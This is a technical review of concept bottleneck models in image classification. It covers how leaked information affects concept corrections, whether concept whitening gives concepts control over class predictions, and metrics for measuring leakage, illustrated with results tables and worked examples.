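L_int has a gap of its own, because it covers only the state in which every concept is correct. A birdwatcher who checks 3 concepts out of 50 never reaches that state. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a term that covers the steps in between. Let S be the set of concepts already corrected and ℓ(S) the model's loss on one image at that point. If the user then corrects concept i, the penalty is

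L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S))].

The penalty is zero if the correction lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged, and otherwise equals the increase in loss. With 50 concepts there are too many possible correction steps to check, so training samples five of them for each batch of images. The penalty can change the head and the residual channel but not the concept predictions, because otherwise the model could avoid harmful corrections by distorting the concepts.

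They first trained 10,500 small hybrid models on artificial data with 5 listed concepts and between 2 and 15 hidden ones, which let them test all 120 orders in which a user could correct the listed concepts. With neither extra term, the model did worse at some point in 84% of the orders than it did with no correction. L_int removed the average harm after all 5 corrections but not along the way. Adding L_mono cut the largest harm along the way by up to 99.7%, although L_mono alone was less effective than L_int after all 5 corrections.

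The bird experiment used 80 different sets of 50 concepts drawn from CUB's 312 attributes, with three hybrid models trained on each set. Each model had 32 unnamed activations and took its image features from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions. Each was tested with the same 512 random orders of correction. In the table, harm is the increase in average cross-entropy compared with no corrections, so a negative number is an improvement.

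| Training | Harm with all 50 concepts corrected | Largest harm along the way | Orders with a harmful state | Species accuracy before corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither term | 0.0198 | – | – | 77.9% |
| L_int | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| L_int and L_mono | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% |

With L_int, a full correction no longer made predictions worse on average, as intended. But 91.2% of the orders still passed through at least one harmful state, and adding L_mono reduced that to 51.4%. Species accuracy was 0.1 points lower with both terms than with L_int alone, but still slightly higher than with neither. L_int raised the mean squared error of the concept predictions from 0.141 to 0.156, and adding L_mono lowered it to 0.146.

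Verghese and colleagues arrived at the 91.2% by counting an order as harmful if the average loss rose by more than 0.00000001 at any point, which is an extremely low threshold. Harmful states were common in these models, but even the largest harm with L_int, 0.0054, lowers the probability that the model typically gives to the right species by only about 0.5%, for example from 50% to 49.7%.

With L_int, supplying the true values of all 50 concepts raised the typical probability of the right species by only about 0.2%, whereas corrections had raised accuracy by many points in the earlier experiments with 22 concepts. The labels probably explain much of the difference. Verghese and colleagues used the original annotations of each photograph, without the majority vote, and these contain far less information about the species. Even with the true values of all 50 concepts, a linear classifier kept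 between 60% and 86% of its initial uncertainty, measured by cross-entropy. Some of the crowdworkers' annotations were probably wrong as well. L_int also had a weight of only 1, compared with 5 for the large hybrid in the earlier paper.

The two papers therefore contradict each other less than their titles suggest. The first shows that a model can leak heavily and still respond well to corrections, at least when the corrections are informative and training has prepared the head for them. The second shows that its definition of benign leakage doesn't guarantee a good response, and that a model may respond well to a full correction but not to a partial one.

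Avoiding harm isn't enough to give the concepts control, though. If a head ignored all 50 concepts and read only the residual channel, intervention harm would be zero in every order, and so would L_mono. L_int penalises such a head only if the true concepts carry information about the class that the residual lacks. They add no such information on training images that the residual channel has memorised, so a model could satisfy both terms even if its concepts had no control over the class prediction.

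## Does whitening give concepts control over the class?

The four positions differ first on the role of correlation. If a concept loses control because other activations are correlated with it and can take its place, whitening should restore that control. If it loses control because other activations hold the same information in some form, whitening may not help. Concept whitening (CW) leaves many axes unnamed, and these could hold that information.

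Chen and colleagues designed CW to make a layer easier to inspect and never promised that it would give concepts control over the class. They state that it doesn't force the network to learn the concepts as an intermediate step. Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether decorrelating the concepts, as whitening does, prevents leakage. They found that it didn't, partly because of the mathematics of whitening and partly because of what the head receives. Later experiments on whitening had more mixed results.

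### Whitening removes no information

Write a for a layer's activations and a′ for the same activations after CW, which whitens them with W and rotates them with Q:

a′ = QᵀW(a − μ).

If the covariance matrix has full rank, meaning that no activation is an exact weighted sum of the others, then W has an inverse and

a = μ + W⁻¹Qa′.

We can therefore recover the original activations a exactly from the whitened activations a′. CW moves information between the layer's axes, but a′ still contains all the information in a, including any about the class or about attributes missing from the concept list.

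If the head starts with a weighted sum, it can also undo CW completely, because a different set of weights on a′ gives the same result. In many image networks, the next step instead sets negative values to zero, so the head can't always undo CW exactly. But the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' networks hardly changed, so they can't have lost much useful information.

The majority-vote task from earlier, with z missing from the concept list, makes this concrete. In the invented leaky scheme, the activations for x and y both contain a little of z, so they have a correlation of 0.1. If we count each concept as +1 when positive and −1 when negative, whitening turns the activation for x into

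0.95x − 0.05y + 0.30z.

The correlation between the two activations is now exactly zero. But the correlation between the x axis and the hidden concept has only fallen from 0.32 to 0.30, and the axis now contains a little of y. The head can still classify every example correctly by adding the two axes, and z still determines the class in half of the cases. Rotation changes nothing because the axes are already aligned with their concepts as closely as possible.

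Because CW is part of training, the layers before it may learn to produce different activations. The equations above don't capture this effect, since they compare the activations just before and just after CW, not two separately trained networks. However, the class loss trains those layers, and any information that helps predict the class can reduce this loss, whether or not a named concept accounts for it.

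After whitening, a user who changes one concept's axis can also change other concepts without realizing it. In the airplane and sky example, where the two activations had a correlation of 0.8, raising the whitened airplane axis by 1 has the same effect as raising the original airplane activation by 0.89 and the sky activation by 0.45.

### Uncorrelated axes can still determine each other

Let z now be a number drawn from a standard normal distribution, such as a bird's size compared with the average. The quantity z² − 1 is high when the bird is unusually large or unusually small. The average of z² is 1, so z² − 1 has a mean of zero, and its covariance with z is

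E[z(z² − 1)] = E[z³] − E[z] = 0 − 0 = 0.

z and z² − 1 are uncorrelated even though z completely determines z² − 1. Correlation measures only how well a straight line fits a relationship, and this one is a parabola. Dividing z² − 1 by its standard deviation, √2, gives two axes that are already white, so whitening doesn't change them.

Suppose the second axis is named "unusual size" and the class is positive when z² is above 1, which happens for 32% of birds. A head with a hidden layer can compute the class from the first axis without using the second. Changing "unusual size" then has no effect on the predicted class, even though it is the only concept the class depends on.

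Whitening stops a linear head from shifting weight from "blue forehead" to a duplicate, as it could with ordinary activations, because no other whitened axis can hold a linear copy of the concept. When the head minimises squared error on whitened axes, its best weight on each axis equals the covariance between that axis and the target, whatever the other axes contain. But many layers usually follow a CW layer, and together they are far from linear.

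Uncorrelated activations would be independent if they followed a joint normal distribution, but nothing in CW ensures that they do. The mutually exclusive concepts from earlier are another example of variables that are dependent but, when the concepts are rare, almost uncorrelated.

### One number for purity, a whole map for the head

The AUC for each axis is calculated from a single pooled number per image, but the head receives the axis's whole feature map, which contains 49 values if the map is 7 × 7.

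Suppose the airplane map has one strong response, near the top in one photograph and near the bottom in another. The pooled number may be the same for both, so the AUC is unaffected by the difference. But the head can use the position of the response, and it might learn to associate a response near the top with an airplane in flight. Whitening also leaves some correlations between maps. It compares axes only at the same position, so the centre of one map can still be correlated with the edge of another.

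The head also receives the unnamed axes, which have no purity score. Chen and colleagues' main network, ResNet18, also has shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. Information on a shortcut bypasses a whitened layer inside the block, so it can affect the class no matter how a user changes the axes.

### Predicting any digit from any axis

Mahinpei and colleagues tested CW on handwritten digits from 1 to 6. The task was to decide whether a digit was less than 4, and the concepts were "is 1", "is 2" and "is 3". They replaced the last normalisation layer of a small, five-layer network with CW, which gave them eight axes. They aligned two of these with "is 1" and "is 2" and left "is 3" out of training, to see where the network would encode it.

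Mahinpei and colleagues then ran three of Chen and colleagues' checks. Compared with the ordinary network, the axes were less correlated, images of different concepts were less similar, and the two named axes had higher AUCs, above 0.9. By these standards the concepts were pure. But when they trained a small separate network on the feature map of a single axis, it could predict any of the three concepts with over 95% accuracy, whichever axis they used. The "is 1" axis therefore also contained information about whether a digit was a 2 or a 3.

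That figure is less impressive than it looks. Only about one digit in six is a 2, so always answering "no" would be right about 83% of the time. The paper also doesn't report the same test on the ordinary network, so we can't tell whether CW reduced the extra information. A feature map is in effect a small, filtered picture of the digit, so most such maps probably reveal which digit it was.

The reported result also comes from a single run. In most runs, only one of the two named axes reached a high AUC, and Mahinpei and colleagues chose to report one in which both did. That choice suits their purpose of finding a model that passes the checks and still leaks. Their network also reduces each map to one pooled average before its final linear layer, so that layer could not use most of what the separate network found in the maps.

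The weights of that final layer are more direct evidence of control. The "is 1" axis had a weight of 0.874 and the "is 2" axis a weight of 0.056, although the two concepts matter equally to the task. If the output is a log-odds score, adding 1 to the pooled "is 1" value raises a 50% probability to 71%, while adding 1 to the pooled "is 2" value raises it only to 51%. The comparison isn't exact, because the two pooled values may vary over different ranges. Still, the "is 2" axis seems to have had little control over the class, and the final layer must have relied on other axes for information about that concept.

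The paper also gives the wrong rule for the class, requiring the sum of the three concepts to be greater than 1. No image would qualify, because a digit can't be both a 1 and a 2. The stated task requires a sum of at least 1. The two concepts count equally under either rule, so this is probably a slip in the text.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, supply the baseline that this kind of test needs. For every pair of concepts, they train a small network to predict concept j from the whole representation of concept i, and record the AUC in a table π̂. They make a second table, π, using the true label of concept i instead. With k concepts, the oracle impurity score is

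2‖π̂ − π‖ / k,

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared differences. It is 0 when the two tables match and can't exceed 1. In the digit task, the true label of "is 1" already predicts "is 2" with an AUC of 0.6, since a 1 is never a 2, and only a departure from 0.6 would count as impurity. The score accepts whole feature maps, so it can detect what a single pooled number hides. But it still describes the axes and not the head, and a model with a perfect score could ignore every concept.

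### What happens when someone changes the concepts

Chen and colleagues' shuffling test changed the values on CW axes and reran the head, and it showed that "airplane" mattered for "airfield". But it didn't set an axis to a chosen value, as a user's correction would. Later work on CW tends to report accuracy or purity instead. *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (2021), for example, used CW in a model that predicts people's intentions, and accuracy rose from 73% to 84%. Accuracy fell noticeably when the researchers left some of the concepts out of training. But leaving out a concept produces a different network, so this doesn't show how changing that concept's axis would affect the network trained with all the concepts.

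The best evidence on whitening and control comes from Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*. They trained models with named concepts and a residual channel, and compared three ways of keeping the two apart:

- A decorrelation penalty adds up the squared covariances between concepts and residual activations.
- Whitening applies to the concepts and the residual together, using the same shortcut as CW but without the rotation.
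- The third method minimises mutual information. A second network learns to predict the residual from the concepts, and the model pays a penalty when this works better with an image's own concepts than with another image's.

Zabounidis and colleagues trained the head on true concept labels, so leakage could only occur between the concepts and the residual. After training, they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, and then with those of a randomly chosen image. If the concepts control the class, accuracy should drop sharply with the random concepts. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy in percent with predicted, true and random concepts, in that order.

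| Method | CIFAR-100 | CUB, original labels | CUB, majority vote | Knee x-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separation | 60 / 72 / 59 | 76 / 77 / 74 | 79 / 93 / 75 | 72 / 78 / 67 |
| Decorrelation penalty | 60 / 73 / 59 | 76 / 77 / 72 | 79 / 94 / 61 | 72 / 82 / 56 |
| Whitening | 60 / 68 / 59 | 77 / 79 / 74 | 79 / 96 / 60 | 71 / 90 / 38 |
| Mutual information | 60 / 83 / 8 | 73 / 75 / 54 | 76 / 96 / 19 | 67 / 94 / 40 |
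| No residual channel | 11 / 20 / 1 | 47 / 37 / 2 | 75 / 99 / 2 | 69 / 96 / 39 |

Whitening worked well on the knee x-rays. Random concepts lowered accuracy to 38%, about the same as in a model with no residual channel, and true concepts raised it to 90%. On the birds with majority-vote labels, whitening helped only partly. Random concepts lowered the whitened model's accuracy by 19 points, compared with 4 points for a model without any separation and 73 points for one without a residual channel.

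Whitening didn't help on CIFAR-100. The concepts were 20 broad groups of five classes each, so knowing the group narrows 100 classes to five. Giving the whitened model the wrong group lowered its accuracy by only one point, and giving it the right group helped less than in the model with no separation.

A residual channel can identify the class even when it has no correlation with the concepts. For example, two residual activations could place the 100 classes evenly around a circle, 3.6 degrees apart, with the five classes of each group spaced 72 degrees apart. The average position of every group is then the centre of the circle, so neither activation is correlated with any group. But the angle still identifies the class exactly, and even a linear head can use it to predict the class. Zabounidis and colleagues didn't check whether their models had learned anything like this. Their whitening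 may also have been incomplete, because they favour stopping after a few rounds, such as two, to keep training stable.

The decorrelation penalty has a more basic flaw, at least as printed. It leaves out the covariance between each concept and the residual activation with the same index, although these pairs have no special meaning. If the code follows the formula, each residual activation can copy the matching concept without penalty.

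Minimising mutual information gave the concepts much more control than leaving the residual alone on three of the four datasets, and somewhat more on the fourth. It also lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points on the birds and x-rays before any concepts were changed, whereas whitening never lowered it by more than 1. With the original bird labels, which are noisy, greater dependence on the concepts helped little. Substituting true concepts raised accuracy by only 2 points, and substituting random ones lowered it by 19.

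Accuracy after correcting the concepts was a poor guide to how much they controlled the class prediction. On the majority-vote birds, whitening and mutual information both reached 96% accuracy with true concepts, but with random concepts, whitening kept 60% and mutual information 19%. Even with nothing separating the concepts from the residual, true concepts raised accuracy from 79% to 93%. True concepts may have settled close decisions that the residual had left open, while wrong concepts couldn't overrule the residual.

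Zabounidis and colleagues also compared how well different measures of dependence predicted a model's accuracy after correction. On CIFAR-100 with 32 residual activations, estimated mutual information accounted for 79% of the variation in this accuracy between models, and correlation for 0.4%. Correlation did better on the bird dataset with eight or fewer residual activations. This fits the earlier argument, since a larger residual channel has more ways to encode a concept without being correlated with it.

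### Grouping related concepts

Chen and colleagues suggested letting concepts within a topic stay correlated. Two later methods organise related concepts into groups, but both still whiten the whole layer.

In *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) arrange concepts in a tree, with "apple" above "Fuji" and "Melrose". Their method, HaST-CW, rotates the axes so that images of a parent concept also score highly on its children's axes. A second loss pushes sibling concepts apart but keeps them closer to each other than to their cousins. In a set of 9,173 agricultural images, the three kinds of apple formed a cluster, whereas ordinary concept whitening scattered them among the other fruit.

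Accuracy was 69.5% with the full method and 69.3% with ordinary CW, and it varied by more than 3 points between runs. Dai and colleagues measured accuracy and how well images lined up with the axes, but they didn't change any axis to see how the predicted class changed. Their concepts were also the classes themselves or groups of classes, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a separate concept affects a class.

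Barton and colleagues' multi-granularity version of CW gives each broad concept, such as "nape colour", its own set of axes. Some axes have labels, such as "red nape", and at least one is unlabelled. When an image has only the broad label, training aligns it with the axis in the set that already responds most. Barton and colleagues included birds with blue napes without giving them a specific label, and the unlabelled axis came to show a consistent nape colour that none of the labelled axes covered.

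This is a sensible way to make room for a missing concept. With 36 bird concepts, the average AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.67 for ordinary CW. Accuracy usually fell by less than 2%, and never by more than 5%. On everyday objects, the advantage in purity mostly disappeared in deeper layers, where ordinary CW already separated the concepts well.

But Barton and colleagues also measured only purity and accuracy. The head still receives full feature maps, and their alignment objective does nothing to keep information about napes off axes outside the nape set. The "green nape" axis also responded to some birds in front of green leaves, so a user who changed its value might be changing information about the foliage.

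### Right angles between directions

Another group of methods penalises concept directions that aren't at right angles, but this doesn't necessarily decorrelate the concepts. The original airplane and sky activations had a correlation of 0.8 even though their axes were at right angles. Being at right angles is equivalent to being uncorrelated only after whitening.

Erogullari and colleagues did measure an effect on the class. They trained a network to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, after adding a timestamp to 40% of the blond examples and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to 50% of the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of those without, to correlate the two marks. The network learned to use the timestamp as a shortcut.

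To remove the shortcut, they subtracted the timestamp direction from the activations. With an ordinary direction, this helped slightly on photographs with timestamps but clearly reduced accuracy on clean ones, because it also removed correlated information that the network needed. With a direction trained to be at right angles to the other concepts, the network did well on both. This is good evidence that separating directions can make changes to the activations more precise. However, this was a single test with a planted shortcut, and it examined removing an unwanted concept, not giving a useful concept the effect it should have.

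Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, use a similar penalty to separate 718 known concepts from a residual channel. They say it "encourages, but does not guarantee, disentanglement". Changing a concept in their model altered the corresponding property of the generated proteins about three times as much as in other models that accept such instructions. The model doesn't predict a class, but its output did respond to the concepts. The study compared whole models, so the bottleneck or the linear output layer may explain the larger effect, rather than the penalty.

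### Reserving an axis in advance

CW doesn't directly penalise an axis for responding to other concepts. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, show why that can matter. They trained small networks to compress colours into four or five numbers and reconstruct the colours from those numbers. During training, they pulled examples of red towards the first axis, using labels for about 83 of 96,064 examples.

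Fraser and Wielopolski then deleted the red axis by setting all the weights into and out of it to zero. The reconstruction error rose by 0.33 for red, as intended, but also by 0.34 for cyan. The network had been using the axis for cyan too, because nothing in training prevented this. When they added a penalty that pushed all colours off the axis, strongest early in training, deletion raised the error for red by 0.34 and did not harm the reconstruction of cyan. Replacing red with a random colour would give an average error of ⅓, so the rest of the network seems to have kept almost no usable information about red.

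These figures come from the most selective of 60 trained models in each experiment, and selectivity after deletion varied a good deal between runs. The experiments measured reconstruction, not classification. Their networks also had at most four other axes that could hold a second copy of red, while a CW layer can have hundreds. Fraser and Wielopolski leave open whether the method would work in larger networks, where shortcuts between layers could let information bypass a reserved axis.

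## How to tell whether a concept controls the class

The four positions also differ on what to measure. Researchers who want pure concepts mostly measure how much extra information the activations hold. Defenders of leakage measure how much accuracy rises when a user corrects the concepts. A model can do badly on one test and well on the other, so which model looks better can depend on the test.

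The invented leaky model for the majority-vote task is a useful test case because we can work out its scores by hand. Its activations for x and y each also encode z, which isn't on the concept list, so it classifies every example correctly. A model that used only the true labels of x and y could reach at most 75% accuracy.

### Leakage in bits

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) turn the two inequalities that define leakage into scores. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is the extra information that an activation holds about the class. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) is the extra information that two activations hold about each other. Leaving aside how the scores are scaled and averaged,

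CTLᵢ = I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y) and ICLᵢⱼ = I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ).

In the majority-vote model, the true label of x gives 0.19 bits of information about the class. The activation for x gives 0.5 bits, because it determines the class whenever x and z agree, so its CTL is 0.31 bits. The ICL is 1 bit, because the true labels of x and y are independent but both activations reveal z. But the activation for x contains no information about y. A high ICL can therefore mean that two activations share information that is missing from the concept list, rather than that either contains the other's concept.

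With a real model, we have to estimate these quantities from a sample of images. Parisini and colleagues use the KSG method, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, which works by counting neighbours. For each of N images, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest image when both activations count. It then counts how many images lie within that distance on the first activation alone (n₁) and on the second alone (n₂). The estimate is

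I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n₁ + 1) + ψ(n₂ + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm. With 1,000 images and k = 3, independent activations would typically have about 55 images in range on each, since 5.5% of 5.5% of 1,000 is about 3. If the activations are closely linked, far fewer images are in range on each, and the estimate rises. A variant of the method handles a number paired with a category, such as an activation and a class.

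Parisini and colleagues report that the two scores strongly predict how a model behaves under interventions and are more reliable than earlier measures. This makes sense for models with one number per concept, since correcting a concept erases whatever else its number held. The scores are therefore useful for screening models before intervening on them. But CTL can miss a leak in a badly predicted concept, and neither score depends on the head. If two heads take the same activations as input and one doesn't use "black bill", both models get the same scores.

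The examples from Parisini and colleagues point to several causes of leakage. Soft activations can carry extra information, a small weight on the concept penalty lets the class penalty push the encoder to include it, and an incomplete concept list leaves out useful information that the encoder can add. A network that is too small can also cause leakage. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues shrank either the encoder or the head of a CBM trained on independent concepts, the activations became less pure and less accurate. Shrinking the encoder had a much larger effect.

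Concept embedding models (CEMs) leaked heavily at every setting Parisini and colleagues tried, as the design of CEMs would suggest. The concept penalty acts only on the probability that mixes a concept's two embeddings, so increasing its weight makes that probability more accurate without removing other information from the embeddings. Leakage is harder to measure precisely in CEMs than in ordinary CBMs, though, because estimates of mutual information get worse as the number of dimensions grows.

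### Comparing two classifiers

Makonnen and colleagues measure the whole bottleneck at once. They train one classifier to predict the class from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the activations. The leakage is the difference in their average log loss, which estimates

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C).

For the majority-vote model this is 0.5 bits, which is all the uncertainty about the class that the true labels leave.

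Makonnen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 50 or 200 concepts, 500 to 10,000 examples and 30 levels of leakage. The estimates generally fell as the true leakage fell. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the steadiest results, while random forests often gave negative estimates. True leakage is never negative, so these estimates are errors, which can occur when the second classifier overfits the additional inputs. In a smaller trial on artificial data with jointly trained CBMs, leakage fell as the weight on the concept penalty rose.

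Makonnen and colleagues checked the estimate against the expected trend rather than a known number of bits, so these tests show that it moves in the right direction but not that its size is accurate. They also didn't test it on real data. On CUB with majority-vote labels, the true value is always zero, as explained earlier.

### Impurity scores, including one for whitening

The oracle impurity score compares how well a concept's activation and its true label predict other concepts. The majority-vote model gets a perfect 0 because the activation for x predicts y no better than chance, and z has no label to compare it with. The score can therefore miss a leak that determines half of the model's predictions if the leaked concept isn't on the list.

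Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the impurity score on five mildly correlated concepts with two sets of hand-made activations. In the pure set, each activation was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure set, they divided each of those ranges into 16 bands and used the choice of band to encode the other four concepts, so any one activation was enough to identify all five. The impurity score was 4.7% for the pure set and 22.6% for the impure set. They also tried four older measures designed for separating independent factors. Three gave almost identical scores to both sets, and the fourth differed by only half a point.

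But 22.6% is much too low. With these correlations, a concept's true label predicts another concept with an AUC of about 0.58, whereas a perfect predictor using the impure activations would reach 1. That gap would give a score of about 75%. A score of 22.6% corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.71, so the small network that computes the score found only part of the hidden information. A more capable class predictor could use the rest.

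Information about a concept can also be spread over several activations, none of which reveals much alone. The niche impurity score measures this. It is computed by removing, for each concept, every activation whose correlation with the concept's label is above a threshold, and testing how well the remaining activations predict the label. The score is the AUC of these predictions, averaged over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 should mean that the remaining activations contain no information about the concepts.

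This score is useful for whitened layers because it can detect dependence without correlation. In the earlier example with a bird's size z and a second axis for "unusual size", z is uncorrelated with the label "unusual size", so no threshold removes z. A small network can then predict the label from z perfectly.

The score has no baseline. The pure hand-made activations scored 66% instead of 50%, probably because the concepts were themselves correlated. A noisy activation also wrongly raises the score. If its correlation with its own label is 0.7, thresholds above 0.7 leave it among the "other" activations, and the score counts its information about that label as impurity.

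Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also scored concept whitening (CW) on artificial images of simple shapes. They expected training with concept labels to produce purer concepts, and ordinary CBMs did have the purest activations throughout. But CW's axes were at least as impure as those of models trained without concept labels, even when the test used only one pooled number per axis. CW's whole feature maps were even less pure. This agrees with what Mahinpei and colleagues found on handwritten digits, and is stronger evidence because it includes other models for comparison. It also fits CW's design, which doesn't directly penalize an axis for responding to other concepts.

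In the same paper, less pure models responded worse to corrections. Two CBMs had similar accuracy, but one passed probabilities to its head and the other passed logits. Random corrections raised the first model's accuracy and sharply lowered that of the second, which had considerably higher impurity scores. Because the two models needed different correction methods, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues repeated the test with two logit models whose heads differed in size. The model with the smaller head was less pure, and corrections lowered its accuracy. These results cover only a handful of models, but they support Parisini and colleagues' claim that leakage predicts trouble in models with one number per concept.

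In another of their tests, 75% of the training images had a background colour that matched the class. The resulting CBM had higher impurity scores than a normal one and was much worse at predicting the class on clean images. It predicted the concepts in those images about as well as the normal one, so concept accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

Neither impurity score measures whether the encoder uses the right part of the image. Raman and colleagues calculated both scores for encoders whose predictions an adversary could change by altering pixels far from the relevant shape, and neither score showed any impurity. Both scores are calculated only from ordinary images, on which those encoders' predictions were correct.

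### Concepts that shouldn't help

Another way to detect leakage is to give a classifier only concepts that say little about the class. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* sorts the k concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first. For each number ℓ from 1 to k, it trains one linear classifier on the true labels of the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's activations for them. The gap between their F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall) shows how much the activations add. The final score is

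LEAK = average of max(gap, 0) / (1 − average F1 with true labels),

so 0 means that the activations never did better than the true labels, and 1 is the maximum.

If we use plain accuracy for simplicity, the majority-vote model has a gap of 0 with one concept and 25 points with two. The activation for x alone holds extra information about the class, but not enough to change the best guess, so CTL detects it and this test doesn't.

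The paper applied the test to an ordinary CBM and to several models that take their concept labels from a vision-language model instead of from people. One of these, LaBo, uses similarity scores between the image and a description of each concept. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the task was to predict gender from 39 other attributes. Each cell in the table gives LEAK and then a version of the oracle impurity score.

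| Model | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.18 / 0.08 | 0.41 / 0.13 | 0.10 / 0.09 |
| LaBo | 0.81 / 0.15 | 0.42 / 0.18 | 0.01 / 0.15 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.64 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.17 | 0.01 / 0.16 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.06 / 0.16 | 0.92 / 0.20 | 0.02 / 0.10 |

The two scores measure different things. The ordinary CBM has the lowest impurity on all three datasets but the highest LEAK on CUB. Across all the models in the paper, LEAK and impurity showed no correlation. In an earlier version of the paper, "big lips" and "bald" leaked most in the ordinary CBM for CelebA, so the test can at least identify particular concepts that leak.

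Low LEAK scores can be misleading, as the paper acknowledges, because a model that predicts the class badly will have small gaps. LaBo's LEAK on CUB was 0.01, but its F1 score for species was only 0.27. High scores can also be doubtful. One model, trained on a vision-language model's yes-or-no answers, had a LEAK of 0.99 on CelebA. That score would require the linear classifiers to have nearly perfect F1 scores with almost any number of concepts, even one, whereas the model's own head reached 0.95 with all of them.

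The test trains its own classifiers and ignores the model's head. Irrelevant Concept Contribution, a measure from *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025), relates more closely to control because it concerns what supports the decision itself. The paper uses "leakage" to mean that a decision relies on information that isn't relevant to it. In a linear head, for example, each concept adds its weight times its activation to a class's score. If the crow class gets 3 points from "black wings" and 2 from "yellow belly", the second contribution is suspicious.

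Schoen and colleagues used their measure to compare bottleneck designs, training methods and ways of reaching a decision. They report that models can match the best accuracy on common datasets using only relevant concepts that contribute positively. But a relevant concept can still leak information about the class. "Black wings" may legitimately add 3 points to the score for a crow, while small differences in the concept's value separate crows from blackbirds. Some concepts should also count against a class, as "knees" did in the robot experiment.

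### Replacing every concept with its true value

The most direct test of a head is to replace the predicted concepts with the true ones. One informal experiment did this on CUB with models trained on each photograph's original annotations, without the majority vote. The jointly trained model's accuracy fell from about 70% to about 15%, and the sequential model's fell from about 40% to 30%. The independent model was nearly useless on predicted concepts because it had overfitted its training data, but it reached 40% to 50% with true ones.

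The 55-point fall for the joint model is hard to explain without leakage. But accuracy also fell for the sequential model, whose encoder had no training signal from the class, so noisy labels and unfamiliar input values probably account for part of the drop. The test also gives only one number for the whole model, so it can't identify which concepts are responsible.

In the same experiment, the joint model's activations differed most from the sequential model's for concepts that were nearly always absent or nearly always present, though the strength of this pattern varied a good deal between models. If the pattern holds more widely, rare concepts are especially hard to judge, because their true values may have little effect on the class while their activations have a large effect for reasons unrelated to the concept.

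The leaked information also took a similar form in models trained separately from the same pretrained network. A head from one joint model worked almost as well on another's activations. Good performance on a second encoder's concepts therefore doesn't prove that a head uses them as a person would.

### Why embedding models fail one test and pass another

Parisini and colleagues found that CEMs leak heavily under any settings, and Espinosa Zarlenga found that they respond to corrections about as well as or better than models with almost no leakage. Both findings can be true, because correcting an ordinary soft concept erases its leaked information, but correcting a concept in a CEM does not.

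The two sides largely agree about what the embeddings contain. Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing their leakage measure by the largest value it could take, which gives

I(Y;Ĉ|C) / I(Y;X|C).

The leakage measure is the share of the information missing from the concept list that the bottleneck contains. Espinosa Zarlenga's sufficiency condition requires the residual part of the bottleneck to hold nearly all of that missing information, so any model that satisfies it scores close to 1, the worst possible leakage score. Experiments can't settle this conflict, because it is a disagreement about whether a model should use information its concepts can't explain.

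Researchers also interpret accuracy after corrections differently. Parisini and colleagues' intervention score compares a fully corrected model with a head trained on true concepts. A score of 0 is a natural target when the concept list is complete, but the residual model of Marcou and colleagues was more accurate than such a head, so its score would be negative. Espinosa Zarlenga sees the additional accuracy as the benefit of leakage, while someone who wants pure concepts would see it as a measure of how much of the model's reasoning the concepts leave out.

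The one dispute of fact is whether leakage must harm interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga is right that it needn't. CEMs are the clearest counterexample because their leaked information is inside the concepts' own representations. His hybrid models are weaker evidence, since their extra information is in separate activations and the named concepts could be pure. These counterexamples limit where we should rely on Parisini and colleagues' correlation, but they don't refute it, because a score can predict interventions well across many models and still have exceptions.

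Neither I(Y;Ĉ|C) nor a rising accuracy curve can measure whether concepts control the class. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the response to corrections an operational test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly. True values make this test easy because they usually agree with the information in the rest of the bottleneck. The random-concept test of Zabounidis and colleagues and the false values in the CEM experiments were harder versions. Both exposed models whose class predictions follow an intervention when it helps but mostly don't when it doesn't help. Low intervention harm wouldn't reveal this either.

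### A test for each concept and each class

A direct comparison between the effect a concept has and the effect it should have is still missing. The definition of control given at the start provides one. For each image, an experimenter sets concept j to "absent" and then to "present", reruns the head each time, and records the change in the probability of class y. A second head, trained only on true labels, gives an estimate of how much the probability should change. The result might look like this, with invented numbers in percentage points.

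| Concept and class | Warranted effect | Model's effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black bill, black-billed cuckoo | 76 | 4 | −72 |
| Blue crown, indigo bunting | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Long tail, brown thrasher | 8 | 80 | +72 |

The average difference is zero, even though the model is badly wrong about two of the three pairs. Permutation importance also reruns the head, but it doesn't show the direction of a concept's effect or provide a warranted effect to compare it with. Retraining on shuffled concept labels tests whether the model as a whole can predict the class without meaningful concepts.

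The test takes little compute. CUB has about 5,800 test photographs and 112 concepts, so setting each concept on and then off in every photograph takes about 1.3 million runs of the head, and the encoder runs only once per photograph. Deciding what to hold fixed and what to report is more difficult.

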